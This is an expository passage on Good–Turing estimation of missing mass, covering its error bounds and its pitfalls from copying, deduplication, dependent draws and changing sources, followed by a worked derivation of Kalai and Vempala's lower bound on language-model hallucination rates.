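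Even the better of the two margins is probably wider than necessary. If the errors followed a bell curve with the worst-case variance, the 99% margin for a million documents would be about 0.20 percentage points, roughly a third of the proven margin. Some of the excess comes from bounding the estimate and the missing mass separately and then adding the margins as if both went wrong together, which is nearly true in the example of 1,000 equally likely items.

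### Could another method do better?

A more sophisticated estimator might have a smaller worst-case error than Good–Turing, but the possible improvement is limited. Statisticians call the smallest worst-case error any method can achieve the *minimax risk*. Rajaraman and colleagues proved, by a comparison with tossing a biased coin, that this risk is at least about 1/(4n) for large samples.

Suppose a source has one common item, whose probability is at least a half but otherwise unknown, and many rare items that share the rest equally. The rare items are so numerous that the ones seen in n draws account for almost none of their total probability. The common item is almost certain to appear, so the missing mass is practically equal to the total probability of the rare items. Estimating it is the same problem as estimating a biased coin's probability of tails from n tosses. Statisticians already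 knew that no method can guarantee a mean squared error below about 1/(4n) for the coin, so none can for the missing mass either.

The limit on typical error is 0.5/√n, compared with 0.78/√n for Good–Turing, so no other method can reduce the worst-case typical error by much more than a third. Acharya, Bao, Kang and Sun have a later paper on improved bounds for the minimax risk, cited in *Revisiting Concentration of Missing Mass* (2020), so the gap between these figures may be narrower still. No estimator's worst-case error can shrink faster than 1/√n, so making the error ten times smaller for every possible source takes about a hundred times as many draws.

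The margins can be improved more than the estimate can. Ben-Hamou and colleagues replaced the worst-case variance in the concentration bounds with one that depends on the source. For downward deviations of the missing mass, they use twice the expected number of items seen twice, divided by n². If we replace that expected number with the 112 Chinese nouns observed twice, the margin at 99% confidence is 0.7 percentage points, compared with 1.9 from the bound with exponent 1.92nε².

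Their bound for upward deviations uses all items seen at least twice, including the very common ones, so it can be much too wide. They show that the bound has the right order of magnitude when the source has a long tail of rare items, as many collections of words do. With a hundred million documents and a missing mass of 20%, these refinements hardly matter, because the simple margin is already below a tenth of a percentage point.

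The simple margins all concern absolute error, the difference between the estimate and the missing mass, so they matter more when the missing mass is small. A two-sided margin of 0.059 percentage points is negligible beside a missing mass of 20%, but nearly six times a missing mass of 0.01%. For the Chinese nouns, the one-sided margin of 7.0 points is larger than the estimate of 4.1%, so the bound does not rule out a missing mass of zero. An estimate can therefore be within its margin and still be wrong by a large factor. Good–Turing cannot keep that factor close to 1 for every source, however large the sample.

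## Checking whether the estimate can be trusted

Suppose a source follows a *geometric distribution*, producing one item half the time, a second a quarter of the time, a third an eighth of the time, and so on. After a million independent draws, the expected missing mass is about 1.44 in a million. The two-sided margin of error at 99% confidence is 0.59 percentage points, about 4,000 times as large. The estimate could therefore be thousands of times too high and still be within its margin.

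A larger sample does not help, because the expected number of singletons stays near 1.44 however many draws we make. Doubling the sample gives each item the expected count that the previous item had before, so new singletons appear about as fast as old ones repeat. The actual number of singletons is always a whole number, so a million draws can only give an estimate of 0, one in a million, two in a million, and so on. The estimate is 0 in about 19% of samples, although there are always items left to find.

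An estimator is *consistent* in the relative sense if the ratio of the estimate to the true missing mass approaches 1 as the sample grows. *On Inference about Rare Events* (Ohannessian, 2012) showed that Good–Turing is not consistent for every source, a result Ohannessian also published with Munther Dahleh. The proof uses geometric distributions in which each item is less than about 0.24 times as likely as the one before. Along a sequence of increasing sample sizes, the expected number of singletons stays below one, so a fixed share of samples contain none. In those samples the estimate is zero, and so is the ratio. When each item is half as likely as the one before, the expected number is above one and this argument does not apply, but Good–Turing is still not consistent because 19% of samples contain no singletons.

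Ohannessian found that, for sources like these, the estimate is only marginally better than a guess, such as 0, made without looking at the data.

### Heavy tails

Now suppose that the second item is a quarter as likely as the first, the third a ninth, the tenth a hundredth, and so on. Rare items have much more of the total probability than before. After a million draws, the expected missing mass is about 0.069% and the expected number of singletons is about 690. The proven margin is still more than eight times the missing mass. But the typical error, calculated from the numbers of items seen once and twice, is only about 5% of the missing mass. So a missing mass below the proven margin doesn't prove that the estimate is bad.

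The number of singletons is a better guide. When the missing mass is small, the same formula gives a typical relative error of about

√(N₁ + 2N₂) / N₁,

which is at least 1/√N₁. With 100 singletons, the typical relative error is at least 10%. With the 12 singletons in Gale and Sampson's collection of noun phrases, it is at least 29%, even if the phrases were independent draws.

Ohannessian and Dahleh gave a condition, called *regular variation*, under which the ratio does converge to 1. A distribution is regularly varying with index α if the number of items with probability at least x grows like x^(−α) as x shrinks towards zero, apart from a factor, such as a logarithm, that changes more slowly than any power of x. Their theorem covers every α between 0 and 1. For these α, the condition is equivalent to the j-th most common item having a probability of roughly j^(−1/α), again apart from a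 slowly changing factor. In the example with probabilities proportional to 1/j², α is 1/2.

Under this condition the number of singletons grows roughly as n^α, so the estimate is based on more of them as n increases. Ayed, Battiston and colleagues (2018), in *On consistent estimation of the missing mass*, showed that the relative error shrinks roughly as n^(−α/2). They also proved that no other method can achieve a faster rate for every source whose probabilities follow a power law. When α is 1/2, reducing the relative error to a tenth takes 10,000 times as many draws.

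Language data may satisfy the condition. Under Zipf's law, a word's frequency is roughly inversely proportional to its frequency rank, so the tenth most common word is about a tenth as common as the first. Ohannessian thinks this explains why the estimate has worked so well in language processing. The law can't hold exactly for an infinite vocabulary, because the probabilities would add up to more than 1. Zipf's law corresponds to the borderline case α = 1, which his theorem leaves out and Ben-Hamou and colleagues later included. They also extended the result to some sources with lighter tails, as long as the tail is heavier than geometric and the expected number of singletons grows without limit.

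If regular variation holds, the number of singletons divided by the number of different items gives an estimate of α that becomes accurate as the sample grows. For Shakespeare's works, it is 14,376 divided by 31,534, or 0.46. But regular variation is a statement about ever rarer items, which a finite sample cannot verify, so a ratio like this cannot prove that the tail is heavy. For example, a thousand draws from 1,000 equally likely items give about 368 singletons and 632 different items, a ratio of 0.58, although this source has no rare items. After 10,000 draws, the expected number of singletons falls to 0.45.

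### No method works for every source

*On the Impossibility of Learning the Missing Mass* (Mossel and Ohannessian, 2015) proves that no estimator based on independent draws is consistent in the relative sense for every source, so a better formula would not remove the problem. For any estimator, there is a source for which the relative error exceeds a fixed threshold with at least a fixed probability at arbitrarily large sample sizes.

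Their proof starts with the geometric distribution in which each probability is half the one before. They leave the first item alone and split each later item into a pair, giving one member a quarter of the item's probability and the other three quarters. They can choose which member gets more separately for each pair.

Suppose a sample contains every item up to and including the first member of some pair, and nothing after it. Let b be the total probability of that pair. All the later pairs together also have probability b. The missing mass is 1.75b if the unseen second member has three quarters of its pair's probability, and 1.25b if it has one quarter. Either source can produce this sample, and the estimator depends only on the sample, so it gives the same estimate in both cases. The two true values differ by a factor of 7/5, so the estimate is off by at least a sixth of the true value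 in one of them.

Mossel and Ohannessian still have to show that such samples do not become vanishingly rare. They use a *coupling*, which generates a sample from each source together so that the two samples agree as far as the proof needs. With 6.5 × 2ᵏ draws for the k-th pair, the chance that the two samples are identical and stop at the right item is at least 2 in 10,000 for every k. So the estimator must fail for at least one of the two ways of splitting the pair, and they choose that way. Making this choice for each pair in order gives a single source on which the estimator fails at every one of these sample sizes.

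A chance of 2 in 10,000 is small, and the researchers did not try to find the largest possible figure. The theorem rules out a universal guarantee, but it does not show that large relative errors are common. It holds even if the estimator's designer knows that the source belongs to this family of split distributions.

Ayed and colleagues gave a simpler proof in which they choose the source at random. They use a Dirichlet process, a standard Bayesian method for generating random distributions, and the distributions it generates here have roughly geometric tails. Even someone who knows how the source was chosen and sees the sample remains uncertain about the missing mass, and this uncertainty does not shrink relative to the missing mass as the sample grows.

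Stronger assumptions can make the problem solvable. If we know that the source is an ordinary geometric distribution and know the order of the items, we can estimate the ratio between successive probabilities from the average position of the items drawn. We can then calculate the probabilities of the missing items and add them up. Mossel and Ohannessian proved that this estimate is consistent. But facts in documents don't come with a known order or formula for their probabilities.

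This limitation matters little for a lower bound on hallucination, because the bound is useful only when the missing mass is fairly large. A missing mass of one in a million would give a negligible bound even if we knew it exactly.

### Copies and deduplication

Even a large sample with thousands of singletons can give a badly wrong estimate if someone has copied or removed items. In the earlier example of 1,000 draws from 1,000 equally likely items, the missing mass is about 0.37.

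| What happens to the sample | Records | Singletons | Estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 1,000 | 368 | 0.37 |
| Someone copies every record once | 2,000 | 0 | 0 |
| Someone removes all repeats | 632 | 632 | 1 |

The missing mass is the same in all three cases because the same items are absent. At 99% confidence, the two-sided formula would put it at no more than about 13% for the copied sample and at 76% or more for the sample without repeats. Both conclusions are wrong because the records are no longer independent draws, and the margin of error does not reflect this.

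Partial copying causes a smaller error. If each record has a 10% chance of being copied once, about 331 of the 368 singletons remain and the sample grows to about 1,100 records, so the estimate falls from 0.37 to 0.30. Copying adds records and cannot turn a repeated item into a singleton, so it weakens a lower bound on the missing mass, but the bound still holds whenever it would have held for the original sample.

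Deduplication is more dangerous for a lower bound because it makes the estimate too high, by an amount that depends on how many repeats remain. If someone limits every item to two records, the 368 singletons remain but the sample size falls to about 896, so the estimate rises to 0.41. Limiting every item to one record makes singletons indistinguishable from repeated items, and no calculation on the remaining records can recover the difference.

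Anyone using the estimate should remove records copied from other records, such as reposts of an article, but keep independent reports of the same fact, because their repetition is evidence about how common the fact is. They should count the singletons before removing anything else. Developers of language models deduplicate their training data for other reasons and don't need to distinguish copies from independent reports.

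The table of counts can reveal heavy copying. For independent draws from any source, the expected numbers of items seen once, twice and three times satisfy, almost exactly,

N₂² ≤ 1.5 × N₁ × N₃.

This follows from the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality. The Chinese nouns pass the test because 112² (12,544) is less than 1.5 × 268 × 70 (28,140). The sample with every record copied fails because 368 items occur twice and none occur once or three times. But the sample with 10% copying passes, so a pass does not rule out copying. Small tables can also fail by chance.

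Near-copies also make it unclear when two records count as the same item. Maurer studies an extension of the estimate in which two records match if the distance between them is below some threshold. The estimate is then the share of records that match no other record. Its average absolute error still shrinks as the sample grows, but matching no longer divides the records into clear groups, because a record may match two others that do not match each other.

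This can make the result depend heavily on a single record. In one of Maurer's examples, nearly all possible records are far from each other, but one rare record is close to all of them. The missing mass and its estimate are both near 1 if the sample lacks this record, and both fall to zero if the sample includes it. The estimate is close to the true missing mass either way, but a second sample from the same source could give an estimate at the other extreme.

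### Draws that depend on each other

Words in a text are not independent draws, since an article about tuna will probably mention tuna again. *Building Probabilistic Models for Natural Language* tested the estimate on sequences of two and three words, using a million words of training text. If the estimate were exact, the count to reserve for unseen sequences would depend only on the number of singletons, not on the total number of observations. The results did not fit this prediction, and *Building Probabilistic Models for Natural Language* suggests that this is because successive sequences are not independent.

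The simplest model of such data is a *Markov chain*, in which the probabilities for the next draw depend only on the current one. For example, a source might repeat its last item with probability 0.9 at each step, and otherwise make a fresh pick at random from a million equally likely items. In 10,000 draws it makes about 1,000 fresh picks, so about 99.9% of the probability remains unseen. But an item is usually a singleton only if it came from a fresh pick and the next step was also a fresh pick. This happens for 0.1 × 0.1, or 1%, of the draws, so the estimate is about 1% when the true value is about 99.9%.

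Shuffling the draws does not help, because it leaves the counts unchanged. It also destroys the order, which we need to repair the estimate. *Just Wing It* proposes a repair called Windowed Good–Turing. For each draw we hold back, we also set aside its neighbours, then look for the same item only among the remaining draws, which are far enough away to be almost independent of it. In the example, if we ignore 50 draws on each side, a run of repeats rarely extends beyond the window, and the estimate rises from 1% to about 99%.

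The window has to be longer than the *mixing time*, which is roughly the number of steps before the source's starting point stops mattering. For the example, the bounds in *Just Wing It* put the mixing time between 5 and 20 steps. The mean squared error of the windowed estimate is at most on the order of the mixing time divided by n, up to a logarithmic factor, and no method can do much better across all such chains. Dependence reduces the effective sample size, so ten thousand draws with a mixing time of 20 are roughly equivalent to 500 independent ones.

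Ordinary Good–Turing can still work for some chains. *Just Wing It* reports that Chandra, Thangaraj and Rajaraman, in *How good is Good–Turing for Markov samples?*, studied chains that tend to repeat themselves and chains in which the next draw always comes from some mixture of two fixed distributions. They found that the estimate, or a rescaled version of it, succeeds under certain restrictive conditions.

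The concentration results for the missing mass also need new proofs for Markov chains, because the existing proofs rely on negative association. Skorski (2020), in *Missing Mass in Markov Chains*, points out that negative association can fail in a chain. If the source can reach item A only through item B, a sample without B is less likely to contain A. He therefore compares the chain with a collection of independent items that are at least as likely to be absent.

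Skorski's bound on upward deviations has the familiar form, but with n/T in place of n, where T is the longest expected time the chain takes to reach any set of items that has at least half the total probability. If the chain moves slowly between parts of its range, T is large and the bound is weak. The bound limits the size of the missing mass, not the error of the Good–Turing estimate, so it cannot supply the missing step in a lower bound on hallucination.

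Training documents are unlikely to form a simple Markov chain, but pages from one website often repeat the same facts. If a collector treats those pages as independent, the repeated facts lower the estimate just as copies do. The collector can instead treat each website as one draw and count the facts that appear on only one website. The estimate then applies to the next website rather than the next document.

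### A source that changes

If the source changes after we collect the sample, the chance that the next draw will be new may be quite different from the missing mass. Suppose someone replaces 200 of the 1,000 equally likely items with new ones after the first 1,000 draws. The next draw is one of the replacements with probability 0.2. Otherwise it is one of the old items and has a 37% chance of being unseen. The chance that the next draw is new therefore rises from 37% to about 49%.

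The chance of something new can also fall. It drops to about 18% if half of all future draws produce one common item already in the sample and the rest follow the old distribution.

We can limit the error if we know how much the source can change. The *total variation distance* between two distributions is the largest difference between the probabilities they give to the same set of outcomes. The unseen items are one such set, so their probability can rise or fall by at most this distance. In the example with 200 replacements, the distance is 0.2 and the actual change is about 0.13. Subtracting the distance from the old source's lower bound gives a lower bound for the new source. But the original sample has no information about later changes, so we have to learn the distance from somewhere else.

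If the source changes during collection, the change may be detectable in the data. Suppose the first 900 draws come from a set of 1,000 equally likely items, and the last 100 come from another 1,000 with no items in common. The sample contains about 457 singletons, so the estimate is 46%. This is a good estimate if future draws mix the two sources in the same proportions. But if they all come from the second source, the next draw has a 90% chance of being new. The estimate is then too low because it averages over the whole sample, most of which came from the first source.

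Splitting the count by date reveals the problem here. About 91% of the last 100 draws are singletons, compared with 41% of the first 900. If the source had not changed, the two shares should differ only by chance. A collection of news articles would probably show some such difference, because recent facts have had less time to reappear.

The most direct test is to collect new documents from the source that matters and look up their facts in the old sample. The share of facts missing from the old sample estimates the missing mass under the current source, without counting singletons. If the new documents are independent draws and the true share is 37%, 400 of them give a standard error of about 2.4 percentage points. Copies and dependent draws in the old sample don't invalidate this test, because it uses that sample only as a list of facts already seen.

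### A checklist for a singleton count

1. Find out what counts as one draw and when two draws count as the same item. The denominator should be the number of draws, not the number of different items.
2. Look at the number of singletons as well as their share. With fewer than about a hundred, expect a relative error above 10% when the missing mass is small.
3. For a lower bound, subtract the one-sided margin. If the result is zero or less, the count has not shown that there is any missing mass.
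4. Ask whether anyone copied or deduplicated the items before the count. Copying makes the estimate too low, and removing independent repeats makes it too high. Be suspicious of an estimate of exactly 0 or 1.
5. Check whether neighbouring draws, or draws from the same website or author, repeat each other. If so, leave out the neighbours when deciding whether an item occurs elsewhere.
6. Compare the share of singletons in earlier and later parts of the sample.
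7. If possible, test the estimate on new draws from the source to which you want to apply it.

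## Deriving the bound for a model that writes without a prompt

To relate the missing mass to the rate at which a language model writes falsehoods, we need to know which statements are true, what the model learned from, and how closely its output matches real text. Kalai and Vempala specify these in a setting that favours the model. The training documents contain no errors, the world never changes, and the learning algorithm may use unlimited computing power. If a model still has to hallucinate under these conditions, bad data and weak algorithms cannot be the only causes.

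### A world drawn at random

The derivation assumes a long but finite list of factoids, such as every possible statement about who ate what, where and on which day. A *world*, chosen at random, specifies which factoids are true and how often people write about each true one. Each training document is drawn independently from the documents of that world and states at most one factoid, in any wording. A learning algorithm turns n such documents into a language model, which then writes documents of its own.

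The model writes without a prompt, meaning it receives no question or opening line. Starting every document with the same fixed words, such as "Document:", would make no difference. Prompts that vary can raise or lower the hallucination rate. The rate falls if every prompt already contains the facts, because the model doesn't have to invent any, and rises if every prompt asks for the names of "the 15 Elves of San Salami", an example from Kalai and Vempala that has no true answer.

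A document that states no factoid counts as stating an empty one, which is always true. The monofact rate and the hallucination rate are therefore both shares of all documents. If 90% of documents state no factoid, and half of the rest state one that occurs only once, the monofact rate is 5%.

By definition, a factoid is true if real documents state it with nonzero probability. Das and Srivastava (2026), in *Innovation*, point out that this differs from ordinary truth. A lunch that happened but that nobody would ever write about counts as false. Kalai and Vempala chose this definition to keep the notation short, and they say that a separate list of truths would give the same results.

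The theorem requires the world to be drawn at random. If the world were fixed, an algorithm could ignore the training documents and output a model with all the right facts built in. That model would never hallucinate, and no theorem about learning could rule it out. When the world is random, the same algorithm fails in nearly every world except the one whose facts it contains. The algorithm's designer may know the probability distribution over worlds, as long as the training documents are the only evidence of which world was drawn.

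In a small example, 1,000 statements about what people ate for lunch are true and a billion are false. The true ones are a random selection from the whole list, and each true one is equally likely to be the subject of the next document. After 1,000 training documents, about 632 of the true statements have appeared and 368 have not.

| Symbol | Meaning | In the example |
|---|---|---|
| p | Distribution of factoids in real documents | 0.001 for each true lunch |
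| g | Distribution of factoids in the model's output | Depends on the model |
| F | True factoids | 1,000 |
| H | False factoids | 1 billion |
| O | Factoids seen in training | 632 |
| U | Unseen factoids | 1 billion false, 368 true |

For any set of factoids, p and g also stand for the set's total probability. The missing mass is p(U), here 0.368, and the hallucination rate is g(H). The probability that the model states something absent from its training data is g(U), which Das and Srivastava call the *innovation rate*.

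### Calibration as averaging within groups

Suppose we sort all the factoids into groups and replace each factoid's true probability with the average for its group. If B is a group and |B| is the number of factoids in it, the averaged distribution q is

q(y) = p(B)/|B| for every factoid y in B.

A model is calibrated if its distribution g equals q for some way of forming the groups. The natural way is to group factoids that the model gives the same probability. If a model gives 0.02 to each of ten factoids, calibration requires the ten to have a total probability of 0.2 in real documents. The 0.2 can be divided among them in any way, so one could account for all of it while the other nine are false. A calibrated model can therefore produce many falsehoods.

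*Miscalibration* is the total variation distance between g and q. With the natural groups, it equals half the sum of the absolute differences between the total probability the model assigns to each group and the group's true total. If a model assigns three groups 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, and the true totals are 0.4, 0.3 and 0.3, the miscalibration is 0.1.

Here are four possible models for the lunch example:

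| Model | Innovation rate | Miscalibration | Hallucination rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Matches p exactly | 0.368 | 0 | 0 |
| Gives each seen lunch 0.001 and spreads the rest evenly over unseen ones | 0.368 | 0 | 0.368 |
| Gives every lunch on the list the same probability | Nearly 1 | 0 | Nearly 1 |
| Repeats seen lunches only, all equally often | 0 | 0.368 | 0 |

The model that matches p exactly is calibrated and never hallucinates, so a calibrated model does not have to hallucinate. But to build that model from the training documents, an algorithm would have to find the 368 true lunches among a billion unseen ones, and the proof has to show that this is practically impossible.

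The model in the second row is an example of what an algorithm can achieve. It gives a seen lunch a probability of 0.001 and an unseen one less than one in a billion, so its invented lunches can be identified from their probabilities. A filter could remove them, but the result would be the model in the last row, which is no longer calibrated. Kalai and Vempala cite several studies that detected hallucinations from a model's probabilities or internal state. They see no conflict with their result, since even an ideal model for predicting text would write falsehoods.

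In a real model, hardly any two factoids have exactly the same probability. If they were grouped by exact probability, each would form its own group, and miscalibration would become the full distance between g and p. Kalai and Vempala therefore group similar probabilities by sorting the factoids by the model's probability and cutting the list into b bins, each of which receives roughly 1/b of the model's output. The bound holds for any number of bins fixed in advance, but it is weaker when there are so few bins that even a calibrated model gets a positive miscalibration.

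Assuming that the model predicts text well is not enough to derive a useful lower bound on hallucination. Developers train models to reduce *log loss*, a penalty that grows as the model gives lower probability to real documents, but a model can have a low log loss and still rarely hallucinate. Kalai and Vempala describe a model that writes only the word "yay" 99% of the time and otherwise behaves like an ordinary language model. It hallucinates less than 1% of the time. The probability of each real document falls by at most a factor of 100, which adds at most 6.6 bits to a loss that may run to thousands of bits for a long document.

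The "yay" model is badly miscalibrated, though, and a simple adjustment would reduce its loss. Horokh and Rizzo (2026), in *Hallucinations and How to Mitigate Them*, their notes on a lecture by Kalai, give the general argument for a later definition of miscalibration that uses a single threshold. The adjustment multiplies every probability above the threshold by a common factor, then rescales all the probabilities to add up to 1. If the model's total probability for the statements above the threshold differs from the true total, moving the factor slightly from 1 in the right direction lowers the loss, initially at a rate equal to the difference. So if no such adjustment can lower a model's loss, the model has no miscalibration of this kind. This is a reason to expect pretraining to reduce miscalibration, but it is not a way to determine how much a particular training run has reduced it.

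### Sparsity and regularity

Sparsity requires true factoids to be rare. For some number s, every possible world must satisfy

|F| ≤ e^(−s) × |H|.

In the lunch example, with a thousand foods and a thousand places, one person's lunch on one day has a million possible versions, and only one is true. So e^(−s) is one in a million, and s is about 13.8. Kalai and Vempala use an exponential because each extra detail in a statement multiplies the number of ways to get it wrong.

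Regularity has two parts, and both concern what someone could infer from the training documents with perfect reasoning:

- *Regular facts*: given the training documents, every unseen factoid is equally likely to be true.
- *Regular probabilities*: given the training documents, every unseen factoid has the same expected probability of appearing in the next document.

Unseen factoids can satisfy the condition on facts but violate the one on probabilities. For example, an unseen factoid about a celebrity's lunch and one about a stranger's may be equally likely to be true. But if the celebrity's is true, many more people will write about it, so its expected probability is higher.

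Kalai and Vempala give a family of worlds that satisfy both conditions. In each world, a fixed number of factoids, picked at random from the list, are true. They are put in random order, and the i-th has a probability proportional to 1/iᵏ for some constant k. All true factoids are equally common if k is 0, and they follow Zipf's law if k is 1. The evidence from the training documents is only which factoids they contain and how often. Swapping any two unseen factoids would leave this evidence the same, so it cannot distinguish between them, and both conditions hold.

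### The average shortfall

In the setting, the world is drawn at random first and the training documents second. Kalai and Vempala reverse this order in their proof, which leaves the joint probabilities unchanged. They fix the training documents and consider all the worlds that could have produced them, weighting each world by its probability given those documents (the *posterior distribution*). This order is easier to work with because the documents determine the seen factoids, the unseen factoids and the model, so all three stay fixed. The worlds then differ only in which unseen factoids are true and how common each true factoid is.

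The aim is to show that the hallucination rate is at least the missing mass minus the miscalibration, or very nearly so. Call the amount by which it falls below that level the *shortfall*, which is zero if the hallucination rate is at or above the level. Kalai and Vempala's Theorem 1 limits the average shortfall over the possible worlds:

average shortfall ≤ max Pr(y is true) + |O| × max E[p(y)].

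Both maxima are over the unseen factoids y, and E[p(y)] is the average of p(y) over the possible worlds. The theorem itself does not require sparsity or regularity.

The proof begins with calibration. Let q be the true distribution averaged within the model's bins. Miscalibration is the largest difference between g and q on any set, and the unseen factoids are one such set. So

g(U) ≥ q(U) − miscalibration.

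Next we compare q(U) with the missing mass p(U). Averaging can move probability from unseen factoids to seen ones in the same bin. Suppose a bin contains 999 unseen factoids with a total probability of 0.1 and one seen factoid whose probability is practically zero. After averaging, each of the thousand has a probability of 0.0001, so the unseen ones have lost only 0.0001 in total. The loss is small because the bin contains so few seen factoids.

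If a bin held one unseen factoid with probability 0.1 and nine seen ones with probability practically zero, averaging would give each factoid 0.01, and the unseen one's probability would fall by 0.09. A calibrated model could then give unseen factoids far less probability than the missing mass.

In general, write U ∩ B for the unseen factoids in bin B and O ∩ B for the seen ones. The loss in that bin is

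p(U ∩ B) − p(B) × |U ∩ B|/|B|.

The total p(B) is at least p(U ∩ B), so the loss is at most

p(U ∩ B) × |O ∩ B|/|B|.

The bin has at least as many factoids as its unseen part, so this in turn is at most

|O ∩ B| × p(U ∩ B)/|U ∩ B|.

The last fraction is the average probability of an unseen factoid in the bin. Its average over the possible worlds cannot exceed the largest E[p(y)] of any unseen factoid. The bins together contain |O| seen factoids, so the expected total loss is at most |O| × max E[p(y)], the last term in the theorem. This calculation requires the bins to be the same in every possible world, so Kalai and Vempala form them from the model's probabilities rather than the true ones.

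So far the argument has concerned only how much probability the model gives to unseen factoids. The remaining step separates the true ones from the false ones. Because the training documents contain no errors, every seen factoid is true and every false factoid is unseen. The hallucination rate is therefore the innovation rate minus the probability of a lucky guess, which is an unseen factoid that happens to be true:

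g(H) = g(U) − g(F ∩ U).

The average probability of a lucky guess is the sum, over unseen factoids, of g(y) times the probability that y is true. The g(y) add up to at most 1, so this average is at most the largest probability that any one unseen factoid is true, which is the other term in the theorem. A shortfall can come only from averaging or from lucky guesses, so adding the two bounds completes the proof.

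Das and Srivastava split the argument into two steps, linked by the innovation rate. First, calibration and missing mass make a model innovate, and then innovation leads to hallucination whether or not the model is calibrated. Their framework lets researchers study the second step separately, including for models that give up calibration.

With sparsity and regularity, the theorem gives a numerical bound. If facts are regular, every unseen factoid has the same probability of being true. That probability is the expected number of true unseen factoids divided by the number of unseen factoids, which is at most |F|/|U|. The unseen factoids include all the false ones, so by sparsity this ratio is at most e^(−s).

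With regular probabilities, every unseen factoid has the same expected probability, which is the expected missing mass divided by |U|. This is at most 1/|U|. Multiplying by the number of seen factoids gives at most |O|/|U|. All seen factoids are true, so this is also at most |F|/|U|, and hence at most e^(−s). Together,

average shortfall ≤ 2e^(−s).

In the lunch example, the limit is two in a million, but the two terms of the theorem add up to about 0.6 in a million, because only 368 of the true lunches are unseen and the missing mass is well below 1.

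The bound requires regularity as well, because sparsity alone does not prevent good guesses. Even if false factoids outnumbered true ones by a million to one on the full list, the training documents might show that each of a thousand unseen factoids had a 90% chance of being true. A model could then divide the probability it gives to unseen factoids among those thousand, and its guesses would be right nine times in ten.

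The proof does not depend on how the model generates text. Kalai and Vempala point out that any distribution over documents can be expressed as next-token probabilities, so writing one token at a time makes no statistical difference. Some researchers blame it for hallucination, since a model may begin a sentence that has no true ending, and Kalai and Vempala allow that it may matter for actual models with limited computation.

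### From an average to a guarantee

The shortfall can be small on average and still be large in the actual world, but Markov's inequality limits how often this can happen. If a nonnegative quantity has average m, it reaches m/a with probability at most a. For example, if the average is 1, the quantity reaches 100 at most 1% of the time.

Let δ again be the total probability of failure we accept. Kalai and Vempala allow two thirds of it for this step. Dividing the average shortfall of 2e^(−s) by 2δ/3 gives 3e^(−s)/δ, so with probability at least 1 − 2δ/3,

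g(H) ≥ p(U) − miscalibration − 3e^(−s)/δ.

This bound still contains the missing mass, which nobody can observe. The one-sided Good–Turing margin lets us replace it with the monofact rate. Using the remaining failure probability of δ/3 in that margin gives

p(U) ≥ monofact rate − √(6 ln(6/δ)/n)

with probability at least 1 − δ/3. This step relies on independent draws, and copied or deduplicated documents can spoil it. It needs neither sparsity nor regularity, because the margin holds for every possible world.

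The step that uses Markov's inequality holds for any given training collection, including the one a developer has, and its probability is over which world produced that collection. The probability in the Good–Turing margin is over repeated samples from one world. Das and Srivastava restate Kalai and Vempala's bounds using the missing mass itself, so their probabilities are conditional on the training data. If the monofact rate replaces the missing mass, the guarantee covers the whole process of drawing a world and then the documents. It fails in at most a share δ of these draws, but the chance of failure may be much higher for some unusual collections.

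### The bound and a worked example

Combining the two steps gives Kalai and Vempala's Corollary 1. For any sparse and regular world and any learning algorithm, with probability at least 1 − δ,

hallucination rate ≥ monofact rate − miscalibration − 3e^(−s)/δ − √(6 ln(6/δ)/n).

The introduction to their paper gives a version for 99% confidence, but its rounded constants are inconsistent. For instance, a constant given as 300 is written as 60 a few lines later. The formula above is the one they prove.

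Suppose a developer has a million training documents, and 400,000 of them state a factoid that appears in no other document. There is one true factoid for every million false ones, and the developer wants 99% confidence, so δ is 0.01.

1. The monofact rate is 400,000/1,000,000, or 0.4.
2. The sparsity term is 3 × 0.000001/0.01, or 0.0003.
3. The sampling term is √(6 × ln(600)/1,000,000). The logarithm is about 6.40, so the term is about 0.0062.

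The hallucination rate is therefore at least 0.4 − 0.0003 − 0.0062, or about 0.39, minus the miscalibration. A perfectly calibrated model would state a false factoid in at least 39% of its documents. If a model trained on the same data did so in only 10% of its documents, its miscalibration would have to be at least 0.29. A model that only repeated its training data would never hallucinate, but its miscalibration would have to be at least 0.39.

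Training on more documents shrinks the sampling term, which raises the bound slightly. With 100 million documents and the same monofact rate, the term would be 0.0006. More data can lower the bound only by lowering the monofact rate, which happens if the new documents repeat earlier singletons more often than they introduce new facts.

The two small terms respond very differently to the confidence level. The sampling term contains δ only inside a logarithm, whereas the sparsity term is proportional to 1/δ because Markov's inequality uses nothing but the average. For the same million documents:

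| Accepted chance of failure (δ) | Sparsity term | Sampling term | Bound before subtracting miscalibration |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.00003 | 0.0050 | 0.395 |
| 0.01 | 0.0003 | 0.0062 | 0.394 |
| 0.001 | 0.003 | 0.0072 | 0.390 |
| 0.0001 | 0.03 | 0.0081 | 0.362 |
| 0.00001 | 0.3 | 0.0089 | 0.091 |

At one chance in a million, the sparsity term would be 3 and the bound would be empty.

The experimental paper *Hallucination, Monofacts, and Miscalibration* (2025) describes both terms as negligible for realistic data sizes, which leaves only the monofact rate and the miscalibration. This is right for the sampling term, but the sparsity term does not depend on the number of documents. It is negligible only if false factoids greatly outnumber true ones, as they probably do for lunches with many details.

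Birthdays have only 364 false versions for each true one. At 99% confidence, the sparsity term is 300/364, or about 0.82, so the bound would be positive only if more than 82% of the documents stated a once-seen birthday. Birthdays also violate regularity, because a document that gives someone's birthday shows that the other 364 dates are false for that person.

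## Testing the assumptions behind the bound

Regular probabilities are the easiest assumption to doubt, because people write far more about some subjects than others. Kalai and Vempala's Corollary 2 drops this assumption and keeps only sparsity and regular facts. The price is a factor of n in the sparsity term:

hallucination rate ≥ monofact rate − miscalibration − 3ne^(−s)/δ − √(6 ln(6/δ)/n).

The earlier developer has a million documents, a monofact rate of 0.4, one true factoid for every million false ones and δ = 0.01. The sparsity term rises from 0.0003 to 3 × 1,000,000 × 0.000001/0.01, or 300. The lower bound on the hallucination rate therefore falls from 0.39 to about −300, which is uninformative because a rate can't be negative.

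The factor of n in ne^(−s) comes from the step that limits the probability that averaging can move from unseen factoids to seen ones. That limit is the number of seen factoids times the largest expected probability of an unseen one. With regular probabilities, an unseen factoid has an expected probability of at most 1/|U|. Without regularity, we know only that an unseen factoid has probability zero if it is false and at most 1 if it is true. Its expected probability is therefore at most its chance of being true, which is at most e^(−s). There are at most n seen factoids, so the limit is at most ne^(−s).

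This limit is very cautious because it allows for an unseen factoid that would appear in every document if it were true. No such factoid could be missing from a million documents. The factor of n therefore comes from the proof's weak assumptions and is not evidence that models hallucinate less as their training data grow. Replacing n with the number of different facts seen would hardly help, because the 400,000 singletons are all different facts and the term would still be at least 120.

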